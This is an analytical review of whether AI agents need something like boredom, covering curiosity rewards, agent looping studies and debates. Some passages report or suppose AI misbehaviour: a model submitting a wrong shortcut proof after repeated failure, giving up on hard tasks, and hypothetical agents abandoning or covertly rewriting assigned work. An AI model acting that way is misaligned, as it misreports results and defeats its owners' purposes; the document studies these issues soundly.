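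AutoDiscovery (2026), by Agarwal and colleagues, rewards a search through scientific hypotheses when its results change the model's beliefs. A result that raises its belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 90% counts as a change of 0.53 bits. If a repeat raises that belief from 90% to 92%, the change is only about 0.003 bits, so repeating an experiment earns almost no reward. A result that is pure chance shouldn't change the belief much either. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when researchers rewarded an agent for the difference between its beliefs before and after an observation, as Schmidhuber describes in his overview.

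Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) returned to learning progress, rewarding an agent for improving the predictions of a model that learns from the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues report that this worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment. This is a severe restriction because most useful actions change the environment.

Schmidhuber co-wrote *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, and its definition of curiosity closely follows his own designs, so it isn't a neutral review. The paper also doesn't report how much any of these rewards improved the models, so it is better evidence that researchers are still trying the idea than that the idea works. Whether language models already in use explore enough without such rewards is a separate question.

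### When a falling bonus helps and when it costs

These systems make it fairly likely that some way of devaluing the familiar helps an agent when external reward is rare or absent. The mazes are the clearest case, because deleting one term left whole corridors unexplored. Schmidhuber also reports in his overview that several of his systems from 1991 to 2002 reached external goals substantially faster with intrinsic rewards. He is summarizing his own work, but a large effect is plausible because a random walk takes a long time to get through a long corridor.

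Where outside reward is frequent, a novelty bonus can reduce how much of it the agent earns. Suppose a known task gives a reward of 1.0 per turn, and a new one gives 0.8 plus a bonus of 0.3 that shrinks by 10% with each try. The agent will choose the new task four times before the bonus falls below 0.2, losing 0.8 in task reward. This loss is small, and the agent had to try the new task at least once to learn its reward, but a thousand such tasks would bring the loss to 800. If the bonus never shrinks, as with noise, the agent loses 0.2 on every turn.

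Some novelty is also dangerous. Amin and colleagues warn that robots exploring at random may repeatedly choose unsafe actions. A robot with a curiosity reward might do so less often, since falling down the stairs is no longer novel once it has learned what happens. But it would still have an incentive to fall the first time, and that one fall could seriously damage an expensive robot.

A bonus that only falls also works poorly in a world that changes. Schmidhuber's agent has no reason to return to a place it has mastered, so it may not notice if that place changes. In 1990, Sutton built a system in which the likelihood of repeating an experiment depended on how long ago the system had last tried it. Schmidhuber criticised rules of this kind for wasting time on what the agent already knows. His criticism holds in a world that stays the single same, but Amin and colleagues report that in Sutton's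 changing mazes, trying apparently worse actions was essential for learning efficiently, even though it could reduce reward in the short run. The recovering bonus in Agrawal and colleagues' model of boredom has the same purpose.

### Is it more than a falling bonus?

In Schmidhuber's design, "boredom" is only a name for a reward that has become small. Erraqabi and colleagues use a separate boredom term, but it also reduces the reward for a well-used route. Engineers could describe both systems completely without the word "boredom".

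These agents merely stop being rewarded when a place becomes dull, whereas real boredom is arguably different because it is unpleasant. A designer could easily make dull places punishing by subtracting a constant from every reward, but this would not change what an agent does if it has to go on acting forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 0.1 from every reward lowers the value of every option by exactly 1 and leaves their order the same. The penalty matters only if the agent can quit, because it will do so if the penalty makes the reward it expects from continuing negative. We therefore can't tell from the choices of an agent that can't quit whether its dull moments count as small rewards or small punishments, let alone whether they feel like anything.

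Yu and colleagues' system has the best claim to being more than a separate bonus for each option. In the example with two throws, familiarity with the left increased the reward for going right. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, the journal version of their paper, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) say that their model covers the function of state boredom as a passing signal. They also mention that an agent with nothing left to learn could stop acting to save energy, but they did not build this option. The comparison with state boredom seems reasonable for the effect on behaviour. However, their results don't show that increasing the reward for the alternative mattered, since the learning-progress agent did nearly as well without it.

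The test that Meagher and Mason used on mink could be adapted for programs. Researchers could keep one copy of an agent in a monotonous environment and another in a varied one, then show both something equally new to each. If the agent receives only a separate novelty bonus for each thing, both copies should investigate it equally. If the copy from the monotonous environment investigates everything more, including things that have reduced its reward in the past, then its history has changed its response to the world in general. That would be closer to what researchers mean by boredom in an animal.

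Even a positive result would not be evidence about whether boredom evolved to redirect effort, because a programmer would have put the mechanism there. A simulation could come closer to testing this by letting agents inherit the size of their bonus, with small random changes, and reproduce according to how much food they find. If large bonuses spread where food is scattered and shifting, and disappear where it is steady or where exploring is dangerous, this would show that selection can favour something like boredom under those conditions. Biologists would still have to find out whether the ancestors of mink and people lived in such conditions.

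## Repetition and exploration in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers don't usually build a boredom term into these agents. If boredom redirects effort, as the functional account claims, an agent without boredom or a substitute for it should continue activities that are no longer productive and pass over better ones.

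A language-model agent can loop, fail to explore or report low motivation without doing the other two. It loops when it keeps repeating the same words or actions. It fails to explore when it doesn't look into alternatives, even if it is making good progress on its task. It reports low motivation when it gives a task a low rating, whether or not it then does the task well.

Even clear failures would not show that agents need boredom in particular. Better planning, or a simple rule against repetition, might also fix them.

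### Passing over the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents by leaving the answers to tasks where the agents would come across them. The tasks came from three standard sets: Terminal-Bench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and AppWorld (chores such as managing email and calendars). For the first two, the researchers put a file with the complete solution in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command whose description included the words "returns the complete solution to this task". Each agent tried each task ten times.

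| Share of runs | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, with extra training on command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: solution came up | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench: agent opened or used it | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench: solution came up | 98% | 53% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench: agent opened or used it | 17% | 6% | 15% |
| AppWorld: solution came up | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| AppWorld: agent opened or used it | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6% |

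When the solution appeared, the best alternative became much more valuable, yet most agents carried on as before. We would expect the same from an agent with no sense of opportunity cost. But the agents were not doing anything monotonous, so it is less clear that boredom would have helped them.

The agents might have suspected a trap or thought that using the file was cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that two of the models wrote after the solution appeared. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. On the software tasks, more than 96% of the unused solutions went unmentioned. This makes suspicion unlikely, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. A model that had learned in training to leave answer files alone might do so without comment.

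gpt-oss-120b was able to find and run the file. When the prompt told it to, it did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 56% when the file was present but the prompt didn't give that instruction.

Prompt design explains part of the gap. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs with a basic prompt, and in 37%, the figure in the table, with a prompt that included an instruction to investigate every file it found. More reasoning also raised the share, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. The file's name made little difference, even when the name was an instruction to read the file first.

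Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is largely the cause. Models learn from examples in which a tool returns what the plan called for, so they get little practice with surprises. One comparison supports this. Command A Reasoning did better on a single try at AppWorld after training on AppWorld's own tasks than after broader command-line training (44% against 35%). Over ten tries, though, it used the solution at least once on 27% of the tasks, compared with 42% after the broader training. But three training methods meant to make agents respond to surprises failed, so the explanation remains unproven.

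Engländer and colleagues also say the settings that make agents most responsive to surprises give the best results on the ordinary tasks. Their results support this for prompts but not for tools. When they gave gpt-oss-120b a file editor on SWE-Bench, the share of runs in which it used the solution fell from 17% to 11%, while its success rate rose from 47% to 51%. An agent with a good tool may have less to gain from looking around, and real folders rarely contain the answer.

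Exploring the environment can also hurt an agent's performance. In one version of Terminal-Bench, the solution was in an encrypted file, and a second file explained how to decrypt it. The agent succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 44.5% when no solution was provided. Some runs may have wasted effort trying to decrypt the solution.

Newer models are not consistently better at using the solution. GLM-4.7 used it more often than its predecessor, GLM-4.5, on Terminal-Bench (50% against 35%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%). The study included no Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 models, so its figures may not describe the most widely used agents.

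### Many answers or better questions

In a position paper with no experiments, Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. They reason that a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so asking for 100 answers instead of one, or raising the temperature (which makes the model's choice of words more random), produces more variety without improving the model's predictions about the world.

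Suppose an agent has 100 equally likely explanations for how a new material behaves, exactly one of which is right. If it tests an explanation at random each time and ignores earlier results, it needs 100 tests on average. If it crosses off the failures, it needs about 50. If it can choose experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, it needs at most seven, a reduction that more varied guesses would not achieve.

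Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it met four conditions:

- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions during the task, from what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

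In open-ended work, they think the agent should also choose what to investigate. They say systems such as The AI Scientist generate hypotheses but still work on problems that people have framed.

One objection is that a model's predictions can improve during a task as its context fills with results, even though its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the model still acts to complete the task rather than to learn, and that the improvement disappears when those results are no longer in its context.

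Experiments could show whether agents ever act to learn, though, and Amayuelas and colleagues propose a good one, which is to offer an agent two actions of similar value for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. Until somebody tests a given agent this way, it seems too strong to say that it explores only by chance. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite Engländer and colleagues as evidence that agents don't improve their predictions from what they observe, but that study measured whether agents used an answer, not what they predicted.

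One of its results does support the narrower point about sampling. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution.

### Staying with a choice that has stopped paying

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) study a situation closer to the one in which boredom should help. They did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, using two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple text games ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers.

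In one game, the model divided ten units of effort between two resources. The more it had of a resource, the less it earned by gathering more, and it lost points if the two totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out fairly balanced, but from step 11 to step 100 it put nearly all its effort into the first resource. By then it had 1,076 units of one resource and 154 of the other.

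The reward for gathering ten units, taking a total from T to T + 10, was

log₁.₀₁(T + 10) − log₁.₀₁(T)

On the last step, this gave the model 0.9 points. The same effort on the neglected resource would have earned 6.3, and the model was losing 460 points a step because of the imbalance. A forager following the marginal value theorem would have left much earlier.

GPT-4o mini fell into a loop in a game about harvesting potatoes that grow back. From step 34 it repeatedly took 2, then 3, then 4 potatoes, and it was still doing this at step 100, although the stock had reached its maximum of 20. It could have taken 5 per step from a full stock indefinitely, so its average of 3 was only 60% of what was safely available.

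In another game, the model had to keep two bodily levels near a target, and too much was as bad as too little. Both models did well with only one level to manage, but with two they sometimes kept raising one without limit. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by about 5 units at a time until it was consuming 325 in a step, and the level ended up almost 11,000 above its target. This looks more like a failure of satiety than of boredom, because an animal in this position needs to stop consuming rather than find something more interesting.

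These failures began long before the context window was full. The models may have been influenced by their own earlier choices, since a language model learns to continue text and after 30 steps the prompt contains 30 examples of those choices. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest this as one explanation, along with a tendency to maximise when uncertain and a drift in the model's internal activity that might loosely resemble boredom or fatigue. Researchers could test the effect of earlier choices by showing the model only the current state, which is enough to play these games well.

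Prompt design probably also matters. A hint that it pays to balance the two resources improved the results but did not eliminate the failures. The models had to answer with only numbers, so they could not work through the problem in writing first. Some runs had no failures, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose show selected runs and don't report how often each failure occurred.

Both models date from 2024, and later ones loop in other ways. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of the model-welfare chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model repeatedly writing an answer it has just labeled wrong. In one case it kept writing 81.0 milliwatts while also writing that the answer was 810. This behavior occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than with Claude Opus 4.6.

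Anthropic's card also reports that testers found Mythos Preview better at correcting itself on long programming jobs than earlier versions, which would acknowledge a mistake and then immediately repeat it. However, it still had trouble considering a different cause when diagnosing faults in live systems. These are testers' impressions, not repeats of the games, so they show some improvement but don't show that the failures seen in the games have gone.

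### Models with nothing to do

In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg describes an informal test of at least 15 models. He told each one that it had "10 hours" to use however it wanted. The hours passed as the model produced text, and the only reply it got was the time remaining.

Most of the models produced a long series of nearly identical messages, which Kellogg calls collapse. DeepSeek V3 kept asking what the countdown was for. Kimi K2 drew one clock face after another. In some versions Kellogg provided tools for drawing or searching the web, but the models seldom used them. GPT-5 did best. In one conversation it invented a programming language, wrote a story in five parts and practised memory exercises, and some of its conversations never collapsed.

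The test was small, and Kellogg doesn't say how many times he ran each model. He judged collapse by reading the conversations. The prompt may also have caused much of the repetition. Developers train these models to respond to a user, and here the user sent almost the same message every time. Each reply added another example of the pattern for the model to continue. A better test would use varied but equally useless messages to see whether the replies still became repetitive.

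Kellogg suggests that collapse is something like boredom. On the functional account, boredom should push a model towards something else, so collapse looks more like the absence of boredom. A defender of Kellogg's suggestion could compare collapse with the pacing of a caged animal that has nowhere to go. But if both repetition and change count as signs of boredom, no behaviour could show that a model isn't bored.

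In December 2025, Kellogg's chatbot, Strix, wrote a follow-up titled *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* It describes 30-round runs in which GPT-4o mini was collapsed 47% of the time, or 34% when the prompt gave it an identity with values and a purpose. But in a further test, two other identities produced rates of 47% to 49%, so the benefit may have been chance. Strix also claims that models that route each word through only some of their parts resist collapse better. However, the models in its main comparison also differ in size and training, and Strix doesn't give the number of runs.

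Anthropic ran a larger test for the Mythos Preview card. It connected two copies of the same model for 30 turns, told them that they could act freely, and repeated this 200 times for each model. The conversations often became repetitive, but in different ways:

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Streams of celebratory phrases and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
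| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The newer models in this comparison still looped when they had no task. Some pairs began by inventing a small project but dropped it within a few turns. The design may have contributed, because the exchange continued for 30 turns even when the models signalled to end it. People who had to keep a finished conversation going might also repeat themselves. The looping did no harm, since there was no task to neglect, and it doesn't show that the same model would loop while doing useful work.

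### Low ratings for dull tasks

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do 1,305 tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral. They gave low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, and higher ones to programming. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

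The models' motivation ratings were somewhat related to their behavior. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with performance, as judged by another language model, and ratings given afterwards correlated at 0.41. The ratings therefore accounted for about 11% to 17% of the variation in performance.

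Difficulty could explain much of this. No model can count to a billion in one reply, so every model will do badly at that task whatever rating it gives. The models' own ratings of mastery and fear were also correlated with their overall motivation. When a model rates a task afterward, it can see its answer and may be judging how good that answer looks. Nahum and colleagues could check for this by comparing tasks of the same type on which each model usually does equally well.

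They also put statements before the tasks. Describing a task as futile or meaningless lowered the ratings and led to shorter, worse answers. But in the statement about futility, they told the model that there was no point in trying hard, so it may just have been following instructions. A promise of $1,000 raised the ratings without reliably improving the work.

A model could learn to give such ratings from human writing, which contains many complaints about tedious jobs. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people thought would motivate a typical person. Nahum and colleagues do not claim that the models have an inner state of motivation, and the ratings are not evidence of feelings.

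The ratings also don't show that a model stops doing something when it becomes repetitive. The models gave each rating before a task or after doing it once, whereas boredom usually builds up over time. To test for a similar buildup, researchers could give an agent the same kind of task 50 times, offer it an equally valuable alternative after each one, and record when it switches. They should run the test both with and without the earlier tasks in the agent's context. If the agent switches only when those tasks are included, it is responding to the record of repetition in its prompt.

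A newer model also expresses preferences between tasks. According to *Section 5*, Claude Mythos Preview tends to prefer harder tasks, and this tendency was stronger than in the other models Anthropic tested. There were also several reports of it giving up on tasks that it said were too difficult. These findings don't show whether its preferences affect how well it works.

### A signal that rises with failure

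Anthropic's researchers also looked for emotion concepts inside Mythos Preview. They recorded the model's internal activity on stories about different emotions and found a pattern associated with each (*Section 5*). They could then measure how strongly a pattern such as "desperate" appeared while the model worked.

In one case, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed at an impossible mathematical proof, then dropped when it settled on a trivial shortcut that was wrong. In another, a broken tool failed 847 times in a row. The "frustrated" pattern stayed high while the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds, and the model wrote in a note in the code that things were getting desperate.

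This pattern is the closest thing in these studies to the internal signal the functional account describes, because it rises when effort isn't working and falls when the model does something else. But the evidence is two selected cases, and the label "desperate" comes from the stories. The pattern might only reflect that the model's text was increasingly about failure, and not cause anything. According to the summary, such patterns can influence behaviour, but the two cases don't show that this one caused the shortcut. Researchers could test this by weakening the pattern during similar proofs and seeing whether the model takes fewer shortcuts. Even if it did, that wouldn't show whether the model feels anything.

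Suppose the pattern does drive behaviour, rising by 1 with each failed attempt and returning to 0 when the model submits an answer. A correct proof, a false proof and an honest statement that no proof exists would all lower it equally. If a false proof is the quickest to write, the signal would push the model towards writing one.

A signal may also do little good if it makes an agent change its method but not its goal. With the broken tool, the signal was high for hundreds of attempts and the model varied what it tried, but most of its effort still went into the same tool. It needed to stop and report the fault much earlier.

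## Whether an artificial agent needs a counterpart to boredom

An engineer could have made the agent with the broken tool stop and report after 20 failed calls. That limit would have prevented 827 of its 847 failures without anything like boredom. Whether other agents need more than a simple limit depends partly on what "boredom" would mean in a machine.

### A rule, a signal and a feeling

Boredom in people seems to combine three things that a designer could give a machine separately:

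- a rule that reallocates effort, by determining when the agent leaves an activity and what it does next
- an internal signal that triggers the rule, by tracking how worthwhile the present activity is
- an unpleasant feeling, which makes continuing bad for the agent itself

A rule for switching tasks can work without a signal. A cook might turn from the onions to the sauce when a ten-minute timer rings, whatever state the onions are in. If the cook instead turns to the sauce when the onions stop changing colour, the cook is using a signal, but the signal needn't be unpleasant.

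Researchers can test whether an artificial agent has a signal that works like boredom by holding constant the quantity they suspect is that signal and seeing whether the agent stops switching tasks. They have no comparable test for whether the agent feels bored, because an agent with the feeling and one without it could behave in exactly the same way.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly distinguishes curious behavior from the drive behind it. An AI probably has to investigate things that surprise it, as curious people do, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive that evolution gave people or value curiosity for its own sake. The essay compares this with survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks because being hit would stop it from bringing the coffee, without being afraid of death.

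### Boredom as a role

In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou defends the strong functional view, which he does not adopt in *The Nature and Value of Boredom*. On this view, boredom is whatever state plays a certain role in an agent's mind and behaviour. He compares it to a chair, which can be made of wood, metal or inflatable plastic as long as its purpose is for people to sit on it. He argues that no single bodily state can be essential to boredom, because people can be bored with high or low arousal, and animals with different brains may be bored too. If he is right, a machine could also be bored.

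An agent has a counterpart to boredom only if it wants to be engaged, finds that it isn't, and that state pushes it to restore engagement. It can do this by finding something else to do or by changing how it approaches the present task, for example by turning it into a game. Switching activities alone isn't enough, so a robot vacuum cleaner that moves on from a clean patch of carpet doesn't qualify, because it never wanted to be engaged.

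It is unclear whether boredom's role in redirecting effort requires an unpleasant feeling. Elpidorou thinks that in people, the feeling supplies much of the motivation to switch activities. But if a number in a program could have the same effect, the feeling might be only the human way of filling that role. A machine could then be bored without feeling bad, which isn't what most people mean by boredom. If the feeling is essential, observers can't tell from a machine's behaviour whether it is bored. Elpidorou doesn't settle whether boredom in machines would require the feeling.

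His distinction between boredom and frustration is more useful to an engineer. Boredom motivates an agent to leave an unsatisfying situation, whereas frustration motivates it to keep working on whatever is in its way. The agent with the broken tool tried one workaround after another, more like a frustrated person, and had nothing that filled the role of boredom.

None of this depends on how boredom evolved. Elpidorou speculates that it protected an animal's mental resources by moving it out of situations that didn't serve its goals, but he doesn't pursue the question. He accepts that defenders of the functional account still need biological and evolutionary evidence.

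### Exploring without boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that an agent can explore without getting bored. The example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would use some of its resources to look for better methods and always use the best one it had found. As searching became less productive, it would search less and make more paperclips, repeating the same method indefinitely.

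Suppose the AI has 1,000 days and starts at 100 paperclips a day. It can spend a day on research instead of making paperclips. The first day of research raises its output by 10 paperclips a day, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The AI loses 100 paperclips by doing the first day of research and gains 9,990. It loses about 120 by doing the seventh and gains about 155. An eighth would gain only about 78, so the AI should stop after seven and make paperclips the same way for the remaining 993 days. If boredom made it spend a tenth of those days on more research, it would lose nearly 12,000 paperclips to gain fewer than 160.

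If the AI has only 20 days in total, it should spend one day on research. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better with age for the same reason.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument and considers the objection that some discoveries are hard to anticipate. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil and find buried treasure, while an AI that calculated the value of digging might not bother. The supplement answers that the AI could learn from past cases that oddities are sometimes worth investigating. It could then always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, and investigate odd soil when digging took little effort.

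An AI with plenty of past cases can learn from them which oddities tend to matter, and so which to investigate. An AI that has only just started learning doesn't know this yet, so it needs some other reason to investigate oddities.

The argument also seems to assume a stable world. In the supplement's main example, an AI that wants tasty cheesecake uses up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one until the end of time. This strategy is optimal only if that recipe stays the best. In a changing world the AI should keep checking the other recipes, but it could calculate how often without being bored.

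Yudkowsky thinks people are different because they want novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, but we now enjoy novelty even when it has no further use, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control. This claim fits the people in the experiment described earlier who preferred the varied button although neither button carried a reward. A simpler explanation is that people have a habit of exploring and don't turn it off in a laboratory. Some commenters on the essay doubted that people care so much about learning new things, and one pointed to people who happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

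The essay raises the practical problem of deciding what counts as repetition when building boredom into a machine. People get bored with the same level of a video game even if the colours change slightly, but not with breathing or with learning from evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that we should want novelty somewhere between these extremes. A program that compared the exact text of invoices would never classify them as repetitive, because every invoice has a different number. A program that compared the steps of its own calculations might classify everything as repetitive, like his imagined conscious chess computer that watches its own code run.

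### An agent that never gets bored

In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor thinks boredom is a poor example of a human value because it serves other values. A commenter on the essay argued that boredom is useful within a person's lifetime because it leads to exploration, and so to useful work and social connections. The commenter therefore expected an AI that never got bored but otherwise resembled a human to be ineffective at open-ended tasks, and wasn't worried about such an AI taking over.

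Another participant thought almost the opposite. Fear of heights is useful because a person who falls off a cliff can't do anything afterwards, but people are born with this fear rather than reasoning their way to it. Boredom might likewise be innate, however useful it is. A designer who cared only about an AI's capabilities would give it boredom during "childhood" and let this fade to zero as the AI learned more flexible ways to direct its own thinking. In a further reply, a participant accepted that instincts such as curiosity help most at the beginning of life.

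The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the claim that an AI without boredom would be ineffective concerns an AI that is otherwise like a human. If people rely on boredom to know when to stop, such an AI would lack that signal. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker doesn't need the signal, since it calculates when to stop. Neither example covers how an AI that knows almost nothing learns to make such calculations, which is where boredom seems most likely to help.

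Researchers could test the proposal about childhood on the maze-exploring programs described earlier. They could remove the boredom term after different amounts of training, then put each program in an unfamiliar maze. If the programs that had trained longest explored just as well without the term, they would have learned something that replaced it. If those programs got stuck, it would be safer to keep a weak boredom term permanently.

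Machines, unlike animals, can also learn by having another's knowledge copied directly into them. A commenter on the essay about curiosity points out that a kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, while a company that makes robot cats could copy everything one robot had learned into all the others. The commenter suggests that each robot could even commit to one idea about the world and follow it until it succeeded or failed, while the group learned from the results.

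Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots and 50 possible routes. It could assign each robot a different route for a day, then give all of them the fastest one. The group would try every route without any individual robot needing a counterpart to boredom. But the warehouse would still need a rule for when to redirect robots to test the routes again.

Another commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives give a learner extra rewards and let it improve by playing freely. A mature AI might plan its exploration without a curiosity drive, but it has to become mature first. This is a reasonable argument for using a drive during training, but it doesn't show that the drive must remain afterwards or that it must feel like anything.

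### Independent learners and dull jobs

Danckert and Elpidorou write that robots are useful partly because they do work that people find unbearably monotonous and therefore do badly. But a robot that could be bored might find suitable activities by itself and avoid unsuitable ones. They suggest boredom would make robots "less efficient workers, but more independent learners".

Bogdan (2023) goes further in *Is Boredom an Indicator on the way to Singularity of Artificial Intelligence?*, proposing that a system with human-like intelligence must be able to get bored and to escape boredom by itself. He reasons that an agent needs intelligence to recognise boredom and find something better to do, so boredom must be an essential part of intelligence. This doesn't follow. People also need intelligence to recognise a forged painting, but a person who has never seen one can still be intelligent.

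Bogdan also proposes that ordinary machine-learning systems can't be bored, because they follow fixed learning rules towards a set goal. He thinks reinforcement learners might be bored in some circumstances, and that spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in timed pulses like brain cells, could be bored if they learn as brains do. But those networks would follow learning rules too, so having such rules can't be what prevents boredom. His emphasis on brain-like learning also conflicts with Elpidorou's view that only boredom's role matters. Bogdan calls his hypotheses provocative and reports no experiment, though he plans to build a system to test them.

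In *Can Boredom be Computational?*, Abd Rabuh and abou-foul (2026) propose that AI agents should use idle periods to review past decisions, imagine alternatives and organise their memories. They hope this would help agents stay on topic in long conversations. The idea is worth testing, but it doesn't require boredom, because a scheduler could start such a review whenever an agent had no work. Reviewing past decisions is also closer to the replay that Agrawal and colleagues associate with fatigue than to the exploration they associate with boredom.

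The case against giving an AI a counterpart to boredom is clearest for monotonous work. Suppose an AI inspects 10,000 welds a day, one weld in 1,000 is faulty, and each fault it misses costs $500. Each inspection is worth 50 cents on average. But each result is so predictable that it provides only about 0.011 bits of information, so an AI guided by a signal based on surprise would soon treat the job as nearly worthless. If it spent 5% of its day on something more interesting, it would miss a fault every two days on average, at a cost of $250 a day.

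An agent that finds its assigned task dull might also leave it for something its owner doesn't want. This can happen without any unpleasant feeling. Suppose an agent's reward for its assigned task starts at 1.0 and falls by 2% with each repetition, while another activity gives a steady reward of 0.6. The agent will prefer the other activity after 26 repetitions, even if the assigned task is still just as valuable to its owner.

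In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Elpidorou argues that "autonomous learning agents need boredom" because they would otherwise stay in unproductive situations, perhaps learning the same fact over and over. But he worries that bored machines might misbehave, as bored people have by setting forests on fire and stealing a tank. An advanced AI's demand for engagement could also grow faster than its opportunities, so people who confined it might have to keep it entertained.

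If boredom is anything that gets an agent out of an unproductive situation, the claim that autonomous learners need it is almost true by definition. But that definition would include a limit of 20 failed calls, which is unlikely to make a machine misbehave. The worry about misbehaviour depends on a stronger kind of boredom, with a growing demand for engagement and few restrictions on how the agent satisfies it. Elpidorou doesn't show that autonomous learners need that kind, and he gives no real case of a machine misbehaving out of boredom. He does say it would be foolish to claim that future machines will necessarily be bored.

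An agent can also restore engagement by changing the task, which carries a less dramatic risk. A bored student might turn vocabulary practice into a game and learn just as much. A programming assistant that did something similar might rewrite working code in a more elaborate style because this gave it more to learn. Its owner might notice this less easily than if it had abandoned the task, because it would still appear to be doing its job.

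### Four kinds of agent

These arguments apply differently to agents with different amounts of choice and knowledge.

| Agent | Rule that reallocates effort | Internal signal | Unpleasant feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task controller | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Planner with a good model of its options | Needed | Not needed beyond its ordinary estimates | Not needed |
| Lifelong learner | Needed | Probably needed, at least early on | No good reason to think so |
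| Long-running assistant with a budget | Needed | Needed if tasks vary in difficulty | No good reason to think so |

A fixed-task controller, such as one that keeps a tank of water at 60°C, has nothing else to do, so it gives up nothing by continuing. It measures the temperature, but it doesn't need to measure whether controlling it is worthwhile. A boredom signal would be harmful because it would be strongest when the controller was doing its job best and the temperature hardly changed. The controller might need an alarm in case the heater breaks, but a person would then decide what to do.

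A planner with a good model of its options needs a rule for comparing them, but the estimates it uses to make plans already contain the information that boredom would provide. A paperclip-making agent, for example, could decide on the first day to stop its research after the seventh day, without any signal like boredom building up in the meantime.

This depends on the model being accurate, including about its own uncertainty. Suppose a delivery planner would save 10 minutes a day for 200 days if a closed road had reopened, and can check the road in five minutes. If the planner estimates a 1% chance that the road is open, checking would save 20 minutes on average, more than the five it takes. If it wrongly estimates 0.1%, checking seems to save only two minutes, so it won't check and may never correct the mistake. A designer who doubts the model could make the planner check a few neglected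 options on a schedule, which wouldn't require a boredom signal.

A lifelong learner, such as a household robot that picks up new skills for years, is the artificial agent most likely to need a counterpart to boredom. It can't calculate the value of a skill it has almost no information about, and it has too many possible activities to try them all. With a signal based on learning progress, it could at least detect when practice had stopped helping. The results from mazes make this plausible, although those programs explored much simpler worlds than a house.

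The robot also needs reasons to do tasks that teach it nothing, because its owner will still want clean dishes after it has mastered the dishwasher. One solution is to let the signal influence only how the robot spends its practice time, and only among activities that its designers consider safe. The robot would then work reliably for the rest of the day.

A long-running assistant with a budget has to divide a limited number of attempts among several tasks. Suppose it is fixing faults in a program and thinks there is an even chance that its method can fix the present one. If the method can work, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. After k failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

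P = 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ / (0.8ᵏ + 1)

The chance that the next attempt will succeed starts at 10%, then falls to 4.9% after five failures and 0.2% after 20. If the assistant has a 5% chance per attempt of fixing another, equally important fault, it should switch to that fault after five failures. If no remaining task has a high enough chance of success to justify another attempt, it should stop, report what it tried and leave the rest of the budget unspent.

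The falling chance of success is an internal signal, but it differs from a dislike of repetition. A bonus for novelty could have encouraged the agent with the broken tool to continue, since each workaround was new. An assistant that is successfully correcting 200 addresses should carry on, however alike they are. It needs to track whether its effort is achieving more than it would elsewhere.

None of the four agents clearly needs the unpleasant feeling of boredom. Its main advantage in people may be that it is hard to ignore, so even someone with a strong habit of continuing eventually stops. A designer can get the same result by letting the signal interrupt whatever the agent is doing. The If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that the chess program Stockfish plays better than the best humans without being happy or sad. This is only modest evidence about lifelong learners and assistants,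 because chess has fixed rules and a clear goal.

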